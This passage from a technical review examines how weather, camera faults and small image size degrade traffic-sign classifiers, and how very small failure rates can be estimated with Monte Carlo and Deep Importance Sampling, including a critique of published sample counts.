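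Fog blocks part of the sign's light and adds grey light of its own. If only a fifth of the sign's light gets through, a difference of 200 brightness steps between a black digit and its white background shrinks to 40. Software can restore the contrast, but it also amplifies the noise fivefold. Darkness has a similar effect. Glare is worse in one respect, because once a pixel reaches its maximum value, no later processing can recover how bright the scene really was. Glare erased the yellow centre of the right-of-way sign that was difficult for the GTSRB contest winner.

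Rain, falling snow, dirt and branches hide parts of the sign. The sign itself can also be damaged. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) lists fading from the sun, dents, crooked frames and water droplets among the problems a road authority should look for. A branch in front of a sign usually covers much the same part of it from image to image, whereas dirt on the lens stays in one place while the sign moves across the frame.

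Low resolution removes fine detail before any other damage occurs. Camera faults produce effects ranging from a grey image to a frame in which faulty video compression has moved parts of the sign out of place.

### Why the wrong answer is usually a similar sign

Most of this damage destroys digits and pictograms before it destroys shape and colour. Losing those details can bring the scores of signs with the same shape and colour closer together. Softmax then gives these signs similar probabilities, because the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, and the classifier is more likely to confuse them.

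Suppose a red rim adds 6 to the score of every speed limit and nothing to the score of "stop". On a clear image of an 80 sign, the digits add another 5 to "speed limit 80" and 1 to "speed limit 60". The network assigns 80 about 55 times the probability of 60 ($e^{4}$). If blur reduces the digits' contributions to a tenth, the difference falls to 0.4 and the ratio to 1.5. A little noise can now reverse the order. Both speed limits are still more than 400 times as probable as "stop".

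Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg (2021), in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, checked where the errors of a GTSRB network go. For each class, they collected the 43 scores that the network gave to each training image and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to them. They measured how far apart two classes $a$ and $b$ are by the Bhattacharyya distance, which is small when the distributions overlap:

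$$d_{ab} = \tfrac{1}{8}(\mu_a-\mu_b)^{T}\,\bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_a-\mu_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\bar\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_a||\Sigma_b|}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a class's average scores, $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix and $\bar\Sigma$ the average of the two matrices. They ranked all 1,806 possible confusions (43 × 42) by this distance, then ran 10,000 test images through the network, both as they were and with four kinds of mild damage:

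| Test images | Errors | Errors between the most similar quarter of pairs | Errors between the least similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 388 | 284 (73%) | 1 |
| Higher contrast | 415 | 299 (72%) | 4 |
| Blur | 565 | 425 (75%) | 2 |
| Higher brightness | 704 | 533 (76%) | 15 |
| Noise | 788 | 564 (72%) | 27 |

Noise doubled the number of errors, but the share that confused similar signs hardly changed. Noise caused 27 errors between signs that the network normally treats as very different, while blur caused two, which is consistent with blur mainly removing fine detail. The noise was mild, with a standard deviation of at most a tenth of the brightness range, and heavier damage could well spread the errors across a wider range of signs.

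Mistaking a sign for a similar one can still be harmful. Reading an 80 as a 30 changes what the vehicle does, and reading it as a 60 may too. *Clear Roads, Clear Vision* (2025), a review of software that removes bad weather from images, warns that even minor artefacts can change the meaning of a speed limit. It recommends judging restored images by whether the rule on the sign can still be extracted correctly, which seems right for classifiers too.

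### CURE-TSR

*CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset for measuring the effect of image damage under controlled conditions. It has about 2.2 million sign images in 14 classes, cropped partly from Belgian street video and partly from scenes rendered with a game engine. The team used video-effects software to add 12 kinds of damage at five levels: loss of colour, lens blur, Gaussian blur, noise, darkness, overexposure, shadow, rain, snow, haze, dirt on the lens and video compression errors.

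The standard test uses the same 3,334 real images for each kind and level of degradation, 200,040 in all. Comparisons between conditions are fair because the signs and backgrounds are identical. But all the real images come from 49 real videos, only about 30% of which are for testing, so the test provides much less evidence about unfamiliar signs than one would expect from 200,040 images.

CURE-TSR groups all speed-limit signs into a single class. A network's score doesn't drop when it can no longer tell 30 from 80, so the scores probably understate how much blur and noise impair the reading of speed limits.

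The original experiments compared seven simple classifiers, including a network with two convolutional layers, all trained on undamaged images. Compression errors lowered accuracy the most, by at least 30% at level 1 and at least 46% at level 5. Severe blur and overexposure each lowered it by at least 27%. Darkness reduced accuracy by a few percent at most, because the software first rescaled the brightness of every image. Temel and colleagues concluded that the worst kinds of damage are those that lose or misplace the sign's structure.

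Later work gives a different ranking. In 2017 the small network's accuracy stayed fairly steady as haze thickened, but in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) a network trained on undamaged and level-2 images recognised only 55% of signs in level-3 haze. The table shows the 2020 network's percentage accuracy at the three higher levels. The last column gives a result from Kaur, Karmakar and Imran's *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation* (2026). A dash means the study gives no usable figure.

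| Damage | Level 3, 2020 | Level 4, 2020 | Level 5, 2020 | Levels combined, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of colour | 87.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | – |
| Snow | 86.5 | 74.8 | 60.9 | – |
| Rain | 72.7 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 92.6 |
| Haze | 55.2 | 54.0 | 47.5 | – |
| Lens blur | – | – | – | 86.9 |
| Dirty lens | – | – | – | 94.2 |
| Shadow | – | – | – | 95.0 |
| Darkness | – | – | – | 95.6 |

The 2026 figures come from an easier test, so they show less progress than they seem to. Kaur and colleagues used 16,670 test images, five times 3,334, and 36,458 training images, almost exactly five times the original training set. They apparently trained and tested the network on all five levels of damage, so they had already trained it on heavy rain before testing it on rain.

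In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 19,610 undamaged images and averaged the results of five training runs. Its accuracy was 57.9% in the heaviest rain (level 5) and below 70% in level-5 snow. The expected calibration error was above 30 points in both. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence in the heaviest rain was nearly 90%, so low confidence would have given little warning of errors.

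A classifier's accuracy in rain therefore means little unless the tester also states the training data and the severity of the rain. Both 2026 studies used small convolutional networks, and larger models such as CLIP might do considerably better.

Kaur and colleagues mainly studied discarding poor images before classifying the rest. They report that this raised average accuracy over six kinds of damage from 77.5% to 93.8%. Nearly all of the gain comes from snow, where accuracy without filtering was 0.7%. Random guessing among 14 classes would score about 7%, so the snow result looks like a failed training run. On the other five kinds, the average rose only from 92.9% to 93.6%, even though the filter had removed the hardest images. For lens blur, the threshold they chose kept just 20% of the images used to set it. A vehicle that discards four images in five has to wait for a better one, and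 an accuracy figure doesn't reflect that delay unless the discarded share is reported with it.

### Crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels

The TS-1M dataset has a separate test for crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. These matter because a vehicle's first images of a sign are small. A 0.6-metre sign appears 30 pixels wide at 30 metres through a lens with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, and a car travelling at 90 km/h covers that distance in 1.2 seconds.

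Zhao and colleagues enlarged every crop to 224 by 224 pixels before classification, which gives the network more pixels but no more detail. The table shows accuracy and macro recall on the small crops, in percent, with the drop from the full test set in percentage points:

| Network | Accuracy | Drop | Macro recall | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 87.7 | 4.9 | 77.7 | 8.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 87.9 | 4.8 | 79.3 | 7.3 |
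| ShuffleNetV2 | 86.9 | 5.4 | 80.8 | 7.3 |
| Vision Transformer | 86.2 | 6.2 | 76.6 | 8.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 90.9 | 3.4 | 87.3 | 3.6 |
| CLIP | 93.1 | 2.2 | 85.8 | 5.0 |

All 19 networks in the benchmark were less accurate on small crops than on the full test set. These drops understate the effect of size, because the full set includes the small crops. If small crops made up 30% of the set, ResNet50's accuracy on larger crops would be 94.7%, 7.0 points higher than on small ones.

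ConvNeXt has twice as many parameters as ResNet50 and loses less, but the Vision Transformer is larger than both and loses the most of the six. Unlike CURE-TSR, this test keeps signs with different numbers in separate classes, so misreading a digit counts as an error. It covers only small images, although Zhao and colleagues' name for it, "low-clarity", could suggest that it also measures performance in rain or fog.

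### Thirteen camera faults

In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) studied image damage caused by camera faults. They took 13 faults from an engineering analysis of how cameras fail and simulated them at 103 settings on German, Belgian and Italian sign images. They trained three established networks, AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2, once on undamaged images alone and once with all 103 damaged versions added.

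The accuracy lost varied greatly with the fault and its setting. The table gives the main results, which for dirt and ice are for the worst setting:

| Fault | Effect on the image | Trained on undamaged images | After training on the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing noise reduction | Grainy image | Down to guessing, about 12.5% (InceptionV3, German signs) | Above 90% at low and moderate noise |
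| Wrong brightness | Nearly black to nearly white | Sharp drop below 0.3 or above 1.5 times normal | Serious loss only in overbright Belgian and Italian images |
| Dirt | Dark spots, changed colours | 74% (MobileNetV2, Italian signs) | 96% |
| Ice | Crystals over the sign | Low | 89.4% (Italian), 97.6% (Belgian) |
| Broken lens | Scratches, dark areas | Low | Better, but below most other faults |
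| Banding, black pixels, rain, missing demosaicing | Lines, dead spots, drops, a mosaic of coloured pixels | Clearly reduced | Nearly 100% |
| Blur, condensation, missing colour filter, missing lens correction | Softer image, halos, grey image, blurred edges | Lower than after retraining | Close to 100% in most cases |

The 96% for dirt comes from a network trained only on undamaged and dirty images. Before retraining, MobileNetV2 scored 96.0% on undamaged images in the same Italian test, so training on dirty images recovered all 22 points lost to dirt. Atif and colleagues repeated this for each fault separately, and training on a fault was nearly always the best single remedy for it. For condensation, however, training on images with a broken lens helped more.

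Training on all the faults also improved accuracy on undamaged images. Errors fell from 82 to none on 12,570 German images and from 46 to nine on 1,159 Italian ones. Atif and colleagues suggest that the retrained networks rely on a few strong features, while the originals used many weak ones. Part of the gain may simply come from more training, because both the original and retrained networks made ten passes through their data, and the damaged versions of the images made the data 104 times as large.

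These good results come from an easy task. Atif and colleagues sorted the signs into nine broad categories, such as blue rectangles and white circles, only eight of which appeared in the German data. The networks mostly had to recognise shape and colour, the features of a sign that survive damage best. The test images also used the same 103 settings as the training images, including the same 36 pictures of dirt, so a network could learn those 36 patterns without learning to ignore dirt in general. A stronger test would use dirt patterns that were left out of training.

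### Random damage and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a particular network fail. It can be too small for a person to notice. Rain and sensor noise are not tailored to the network, so they have to change an image much more to cause an error.

A linear approximation shows how large the difference is. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by some margin, and changing pixel value $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes that margin by $w_i\delta_i$. If each $\delta_i$ is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of

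$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}$$

An attacker who knows the network chooses every sign so that the effects add up, and lowers the margin by

$$\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|$$

When all the weights have the same size, an attacker lowers the margin by about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as random noise typically changes it, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so the factor is about 55. The chance that random noise lowers the margin by even a tenth as much as the attacker does is less than 1 in 50 million. A classifier can therefore pass a million tests with random noise and still fail on an attacker's perturbation that is no larger than the noise.

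Resistance to adversarial attacks doesn't carry over to weather. Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to fool it, usually with a strict limit on how far each pixel may change. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues set the limit at 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Heavy rain changes many pixels by far more than that and adds patterns, such as streaks, that the training never produced. Their adversarially trained network recognised 54.0% of signs in level-5 rain, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training.

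Adversarial training sometimes improves accuracy on degraded images. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, it scored lower than ordinary training in seven of 12 comparisons, including all those on rain and loss of colour, but it raised accuracy in level-3 haze from 55.2% to 83.8%. Nobody could have inferred that gain from the network's resistance to attacks, so robustness to attacks and robustness to image degradation need separate tests.

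### Choosing the images and levels

With synthetic damage, a tester can easily compare the same sign with and without a known level of rain. Images of real damage are harder to get. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* reports collecting only 89 images of damaged signs and adding 317 from a public dataset and 300 altered with software.

Synthetic damage may leave out something that matters. CURE-TSR darkens clear daytime images, so its dark images lack much of the noise and motion blur that a camera would add at night, and the high accuracies on them are probably too optimistic. CURE-TSR also applies one kind of damage at a time, while a wet night combines several. A sensible compromise is to use synthetic images to find the levels at which accuracy falls, then record a smaller set of real images near those levels to check whether the network fails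 there too.

Temel, Alshawi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* that they set the severity levels by eye. Level 1 leaves signs as visible as before, and level 5 makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) lists the underlying settings. The radius of the lens blur rises from 2 to 10 in equal steps, but the amount of noise goes 20, 40, 60, 70, 71, so levels 4 and 5 are almost the same for noise.

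The software also damaged whole video frames before anyone cropped the signs, so the same blur can make a sign 15 pixels wide unreadable and barely affect one 200 pixels wide, yet both count as level 5. Stating blur as a fraction of the sign's width, and noise as a fraction of the contrast between digit and background, would be more informative and would make results from different cameras and datasets comparable.

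General measures of image quality don't solve this. Kaur and colleagues used structural similarity, which compares a damaged image with its undamaged original on a scale where 1 means identical. The best threshold was 0.8 for snow and 0.05 for darkness, so a very dark image can score close to zero and still be easy to classify. The measure also needs the undamaged original, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have.

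Some damaged images are unreadable for anyone. CURE-TSR includes crops as small as 3 by 7 pixels, and a severe compression error can move the sign out of the crop entirely. A wrong answer on such an image shows only that the information is gone. A tester can find these cases by showing several people the damaged crops without the originals. If people identify 95% of the signs in some condition and the network classifies 60% correctly, better training or a better network might close much of the gap. If people also identify only 60%, improving the camera is more likely to help. Unreadable images should still count towards the failure rate, because the vehicle will encounter them, but the network should ideally report low confidence on them.

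Many of the worst crops might never reach the classifier in a complete system, because the detector may miss those signs. Temel and colleagues report that in a 2017 competition on the videos from which CURE-TSR comes, the best detector found only 32% of the signs over all conditions. CURE-TSR's crops are taken from the labelled positions, whether or not a detector would have found the sign. Estimating how a complete system behaves requires running the detector on the damaged frames and classifying the crops it returns, including those that are off centre.

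Each condition should count towards the failure rate in proportion to its share of the sign images a vehicle records. Suppose 93% of images are clear with 1% errors, 5% show light rain with 5% errors, 1% are dark with 5% errors, and 1% show heavy rain with 42% errors, about the rate that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured. The failure rate is then 1.65%, and heavy rain causes a quarter of it. A simple average over the four conditions would give 13.25%. CURE-TSR's overall average is also a simple one, because the dataset has the same number of images for each of its 60 combinations of kind and level of degradation. The shares have to come from the vehicle's recordings or local weather data, and they will differ between Norway and Spain.

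### Rare signs in damaged images

No published study seems to test rare classes and damaged images together. CURE-TSR has only 14 classes, Atif and colleagues merged their classes into nine, and TS-1M tests rare classes and small crops separately.

Bayes' rule gives good reason to expect rarity and image damage to be worse together than either is alone. Suppose the rare sign in the earlier example, outnumbered by 999 to 1, is damaged so that the image's evidence for the correct sign falls from a million to one down to a thousand to one. The odds in favour of the rare sign are then barely better than even, while an equally damaged common sign still has odds of 999,000 to 1 in its favour.

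The small-crop results may point in the same direction. ResNet50 loses 4.9 points of accuracy on small crops but 8.7 points of macro recall, so classes with few images are probably affected more than classes with many. CLIP shows the same pattern, while ConvNeXt loses about the same on both measures. This is weak evidence because a class may have only a handful of small crops, and some may have none.

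A direct test, which would not be difficult to set up, would apply the same damage to clear images of rare and common signs and compare how far recall falls. If recall fell from 98% to 90% on common signs and from 85% to 60% on rare ones, the drop would be about three times as large for rare signs. The upper limits for small classes would still apply, because 600 images made by applying 60 kinds and levels of damage to ten signs show only ten physical signs.

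## Estimating a very small failure rate

No test set of real signs is large enough to reveal a failure rate of one in a million. The GTSRB test images cover only 421 physical signs, so a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 0.7%. To study smaller rates, testers generate inputs on a computer, for instance by adding random noise to a photograph of a sign. This makes millions of tests possible, but random sampling can still require more tests than are practical to run.

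### The rate depends on the input distribution

Let $X$ be a random input drawn from a distribution $p$, and let $S$ be the set of inputs that the classifier misreads. The failure rate is

$$\mu = P_{X \sim p}(X \in S) = \int 1_S(x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

where $1_S(x)$ is 1 if the classifier misreads $x$ and 0 if not.

A classifier's failure rate depends on the distribution of images it is tested on. Arief and colleagues tested a version of MicronNet, a small network for cheap hardware, that misreads about 1.3% of the GTSRB test images. They then added noise to images it had read correctly, and estimated that it misreads about two in a million of the noisy images. The first rate is about 6,500 times the second, and both may be right. A failure rate means little unless the tester states where the images came from, how often each one occurs and how they were altered.

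### How many random tests are enough

Naive Monte Carlo draws $n$ inputs from $p$, counts the failures and divides by $n$. Each test is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability $\mu$ and has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$. The average of $n$ independent tests has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/n$. Dividing its standard deviation by its mean gives the relative error:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/n}}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}}$$

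Solving for $n$,

$$n = \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating a failure rate of two in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 50 million tests. These would produce about 100 failures, and for small rates the relative error is one over the square root of the number of failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent rule of thumb, that estimating a rate of $10^{-r}$ with a 10% error takes about $10^{r+2}$ samples.

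A relative error of 10% is one standard deviation, so about a third of such estimates will be off by more than 10%. Stricter goals cost more:

| Goal, for a rate of two in a million | Tests needed | Failures expected |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error of 20% | 12.5 million | 25 |
| Relative error of 10% | 50 million | 100 |
| Within 10% of the truth with 95% probability (normal approximation) | 192 million | 384 |
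| The same, guaranteed by Chebyshev's inequality | 1 billion | 2,000 |

Sometimes a tester only has to show that the failure rate is below a limit. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for rare classes, 1.5 million tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below two in a million. But a classifier has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true rate is one in a million, it has only a 22% chance of passing, and at one in ten million the chance is 86%.

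The formula for $n$ depends on the failure rate being estimated. The usual solution is to keep testing until a set number of failures has occurred. Stopping at 100 failures gives a relative error of about 10% whatever the rate. This takes about 10 million tests if the rate is ten in a million, and about 50 million if it is two in a million.

Bai and Lam (2023) studied both ways of sampling in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*. They found that the textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, can contain the true rate less often than it should. The exact binomial interval always reaches its stated confidence but is somewhat too wide. The difference is large when failures are few. One failure in 100,000 tests gives an estimate of ten in a million, and the normal 95% interval runs from minus 10 to plus 30 in a million. The exact interval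 runs from 0.25 to 56 in a million, which better reflects how uncertain an estimate based on one failure is.

Bai and Lam also make a case for naive sampling, which needs only independent draws from the right distribution. Computing is now cheap enough to make a great many draws. Cleverer methods need assumptions about where failures lie, which are hard to check for something as complicated as a neural network.

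### Importance sampling with one variable

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral:

$$\mu = \int 1_S(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = E_{X \sim q}\bigl[1_S(X)\,L(X)\bigr], \qquad L(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The weight $L$ is called the likelihood ratio. If $q$ produces an input a thousand times as often as $p$ does, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1000. The average converges to the true failure rate for any $q$ that can produce every possible failure, but how quickly it converges depends heavily on $q$.

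If a system fails when a random number $X$ from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 4, its true failure rate is 31.7 in a million. Naive sampling would need about 3.2 million draws to estimate this rate with a relative error of 10%.

Now draw from a normal distribution with mean 4 instead. Half the draws fail. The weight of a draw is

$$L(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x}$$

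Suppose the first five draws are 3.2, 4.1, 4.5, 3.7 and 5.3. The first and fourth are not failures and count as zero. The other three have weights of 224.9, 45.4 and 1.9 in a million. Their sum is 272.1, and dividing by five gives an estimate of 54.4 in a million. That is 72% too high, but five draws with the naive method would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

The variance can be calculated exactly here. A shift to 4 needs about 450 draws for a relative error of 10%, one seven-thousandth of the number needed with naive sampling. Larger shifts need more draws, about 3,200 for a shift to 6 and 1.1 million for a shift to 8, because nearly all the draws land far beyond the boundary, while the common failures, just above 4, turn up rarely and with huge weights.

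The ideal $q$ would be the original distribution $p$ restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal $\mu$, so a single draw would give $\mu$ exactly. Constructing this distribution requires knowing $\mu$ and the whole of $S$, so practical methods approximate it. In the example, the best simple choice is to centre $q$ on the failure most likely under $p$, which is the point 4.

### Deep IS

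Arief and colleagues do this for a traffic-sign classifier with a method called Deep Importance Sampling (Deep IS). The input is an image of 32 × 32 pixels, treated as 1,024 numbers. The failure region has no known formula, so they train a second network to approximate it.

The method starts with a set of inputs labelled by whether the classifier read them correctly. A small network $g$ learns from these labels to predict failures, with $g(x) \ge 0$ meaning "failure". In the sign experiment, $g$ had four layers of 32, 16, 8 and 16 units. Every unit is a ReLU, which outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so the boundary of the predicted failure region consists of flat pieces.

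The next step finds the most likely points in that region. For Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$ around an image $\lambda$, the most likely failure is the solution of

$$\min_x\; (x-\lambda)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \ge 0$$

When the noise is equally strong on every pixel, this is the predicted failure with the smallest total squared change from the original image. It is called a dominating point. Each such point $a$ accounts for the half of the input space that lies beyond a flat cut through $a$. The search then repeats in what remains, adding for each earlier point the constraint

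$$(a-\lambda)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-a) < 0$$

and continues until no predicted failures are left uncovered.

Each search is a mixed-integer optimisation, a problem in which some variables can be any number and others must be whole numbers. A ReLU with weighted input $u$ and output $s$ is described by a variable $z$ that is either 0 or 1, a large constant $M$, and four inequalities:

$$s \ge u, \qquad s \ge 0, \qquad s \le u + M(1-z), \qquad s \le Mz$$

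If $z = 1$, these constraints force $s = u$, and if $z = 0$, they force $s = 0$. The network $g$ has 72 units, each with one on-off variable, so there are up to $2^{72}$ combinations. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each one, but $g$ still has to be small because there are so many.

With $K$ dominating points in hand, Deep IS draws new images from an equal mixture of $K$ Gaussians, one centred on each point, runs the real classifier on them and averages the weighted failures:

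$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1_S(x_i)\,\frac{\phi(x_i;\lambda,\Sigma)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{a}\phi(x_i;a,\Sigma)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the Gaussian density. Because the final step uses the real classifier, errors in $g$ don't bias the formula itself, but they do put samples in the wrong places. This makes the estimate converge more slowly and can keep the samples from reaching some failures.

A simple geometric case shows why such a small shift can work in 1,024 dimensions. Suppose the misread versions of one image all lie beyond a single flat boundary, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel crosses it twice in a million draws. The boundary is then 4.61 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.92. A typical noise pattern is much longer, about $0.2\sqrt{1024} = 6.4$, but it points in a random direction and has almost no component towards the boundary. Deep IS adds a shift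 of 0.92 towards the boundary and leaves the rest of the noise random. The earlier linear example showed the same difference between random noise and an adversarial perturbation, and the first dominating point is in effect the smallest perturbation that fools $g$.

### The MicronNet experiment

Arief and colleagues took one image from each class that MicronNet had read correctly and added Gaussian noise to every pixel. They then compared how many samples each method needed for a relative error of 10%. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, an extended version of the same work, added a further method at the lower noise level:

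| Method | Samples, σ = 0.3 | Estimate ÷ naive estimate | Samples, σ = 0.2 | Estimate ÷ naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 90,239 | 1 | 18,181,798 | 1 |
| Deep IS | 44,204 | 0.91 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 21,203 | 10.02 | 118,370 | 14.26 |
| Iterative upper bound | – | – | 199,372 | 9.54 |

At σ = 0.3, MicronNet misread about 8.6 in 10,000 noisy images, and Deep IS needed half as many samples as the naive method to estimate that rate. At σ = 0.2, the rate was about two in a million, and the reported reduction in samples was 43-fold. The reduction grows as failures become rarer because the number of samples the naive method needs is proportional to $1/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the failure rate.

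The upper-bound method needs the fewest samples, but it estimates an upper bound on the failure rate rather than the rate itself. It lowers the threshold on $g$ until the predicted failure region should enclose the real one, then estimates the probability of that larger region. The iterative version gets a tighter fit by collecting its training data in batches and sampling each new batch near the predicted failures.

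The sample count makes the estimate look better than it is. A relative error of 10% on an estimate of 28.8 in a million is an uncertainty of 2.9 in a million, which is more than the entire rate the experiment was meant to measure. A loose bound might still be enough to pass a classifier whose permitted rate is 100 in a million, but it would be useless for choosing between two classifiers with rates of two and four in a million.

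The bound's guarantee probably doesn't apply to images. The proof assumes that raising any coordinate of a failing input leaves it a failure. That is reasonable for a quantity such as the closing speed between two cars, but hard to believe for pixels. Brightening a few pixels might turn a 3 into an 8, and brightening their neighbours might wash the digit out or restore it. The estimates in the table were higher than the naive ones, but this was observed at only two noise levels.

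### The missing 18 million samples

By the formula above, estimating a failure rate of two in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 50 million naive samples. The reported 18.2 million would give 36 failures and a relative error of 17%. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives about 116,000 samples, while the reported number is 90,239. Chance could explain that difference if the experimenters stopped as soon as the measured error reached 10%, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between 18.2 million and 50 million.

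The sample-size condition in both papers is

$$n \ge \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of missing the target accuracy. Setting $\mu$ to 1.1 in a million and $\delta\varepsilon^2$ to 0.05 gives exactly 18,181,798. So the figure looks like the output of this formula and not a count from a run, with a rate about half the one reported. The value 0.05 is also odd. With $\delta$ at the 5% that the papers suggest, it corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1$, an error of 100%.

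Correcting the baseline to 50 million samples would make Deep IS look better. If Deep IS really does reach a relative error of 10% with 418,983 samples at a failure rate of two in a million, it reduces the number of samples 119-fold instead of 43-fold.

A more serious problem is that it is unclear whether the Deep IS estimate was independently checked. The conference paper reports computing the reference rate from more than 18 million naive samples. The extended paper mentions one failure in "the whole 100,000 samples" and takes the rate of two in a million from Deep IS itself. If the 18 million samples were run, about 36 failures would place the true rate between roughly 1.4 and 2.8 in a million, which would support the Deep IS estimate of 2.04 reasonably well. If they were not, the only independent evidence at this noise level is the single failure, whose exact interval of 0.25 to 56 in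 a million contains both the Deep IS estimate and the upper bound that is 14 times higher.

The extended paper also reports a 659-fold saving at σ = 0.125. For this figure, it states that the naive sample size was approximated from the formula because the run would have taken too long. The formula requires a failure rate, which presumably came from Deep IS, since there was no naive run. If that estimate were half the true rate, it would double both the calculated baseline and the apparent saving, so a larger underestimate would make the method look better. The 659-fold figure is best read as an illustration of how the saving grows as failures become rarer.

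At σ = 0.3, where everyone agrees that the naive run was done, the two estimates differ by 9%. Two independent estimates with relative errors of 10% each typically differ by about 14%, so the agreement is good, but it doesn't rule out a bias of 20%.

### Three days of optimisation

The number of samples doesn't include the time spent deciding where to sample. Arief and colleagues searched for dominating points for 72 hours and stopped after finding 100, though they believed there were far more.

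MicronNet and its inputs are small, so it seems cautious to assume that a graphics processor can classify 10,000 noisy images a second. At that speed, 18.2 million images would take 30 minutes and 50 million would take 83 minutes. In 72 hours the naive method could classify 2.6 billion images, enough to estimate a failure rate of four in 100 million with a relative error of 10%. Even at 1,000 images a second, the 50 million would take only 14 hours. For this classifier at this noise level, Deep IS appears to have been much slower than the naive method it was meant to replace.

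With equal noise on every pixel, the dominating points are the same for every σ, so one Deep IS search can serve a whole range of noise levels. Deep IS can also take less time overall when each test is slow. If each test were a driving simulation lasting one second, 50 million tests would take 579 days, while the Deep IS samples would take five days, plus three for the search. But a developer who retrains the classifier has to collect new failures, train a new $g$ and search again.

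The reported accuracy of $g$ in predicting whether MicronNet will read an image correctly is 96.5%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the papers don't give the share of images that were failures. If 1.3% were failures, a predictor that never predicted a failure would be 98.7% accurate. On 40,000 such images, a predictor with 96.5% accuracy would make 1,400 mistakes, enough to miss all 520 failures and raise 880 false alarms. The same accuracy would be impressive if half the images were failures. To judge $g$, a tester needs to know its recall on failures.

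The images used to train $g$ also had no added noise. From them, $g$ could learn that MicronNet often misreads dark or washed-out signs. But the search uses $g$ to find small noise patterns that make MicronNet misread a clear sign, and the training images included no examples of these. The drop in relative error suggests that many of the 100 points were still useful. They were far from ideal, because with one flat boundary and the exact nearest point, about 520 samples would be enough at a rate of two in a million, rather than 418,983. Part of that gap surely comes from having 43 images and many boundaries.

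### When a failure region is missed

The one-variable example shows what can go wrong if the system also fails when $X$ is below −4.04. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) works through this case. The second region adds 26.7 failures in a million to the first region's 31.7, for a true rate of 58.4. A tester who knows only about the first region samples around 4, and those samples fall below −4.04 about once in two quadrillion draws.

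With 1,000 draws, the estimate is about 31.7 in a million, which is 46% too low. The measured relative error is only 7%, and nothing in the data reveals the bigger error. The method is still mathematically unbiased, because one draw in two quadrillion would have a weight of about 31 billion and make up the difference, but no experiment will ever include that draw.

Sampling half the time around 4 and half around −4 solves the problem, and only about 460 draws are needed for a relative error of 10% on the full rate. The hard part is knowing that the second region exists. In a more elaborate test with a ten-step random walk, Bai and colleagues deliberately left out one of two equally important regions. Their estimates were about half the true rate at all six levels of rarity. At the rarest level, the interval was 0.88 to 1.01 in ten million, while the true rate was 1.9 in ten million.

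Bai and colleagues also have evidence that stopping the search at 100 points may not matter much. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and added noise to one image that it had classified correctly. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week. They then estimated the failure rate using from one to 41 points, and the estimates hardly changed. The estimates also agreed with the results of ten billion naive samples, at failure rates between 0.3 and 12 in a million.

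Using a single point made the confidence intervals less reliable. At three of the four noise levels, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 87% to 89% of the time. With 100 points, they did so 93% to 95% of the time. This loss of coverage is modest compared with missing half the failures.

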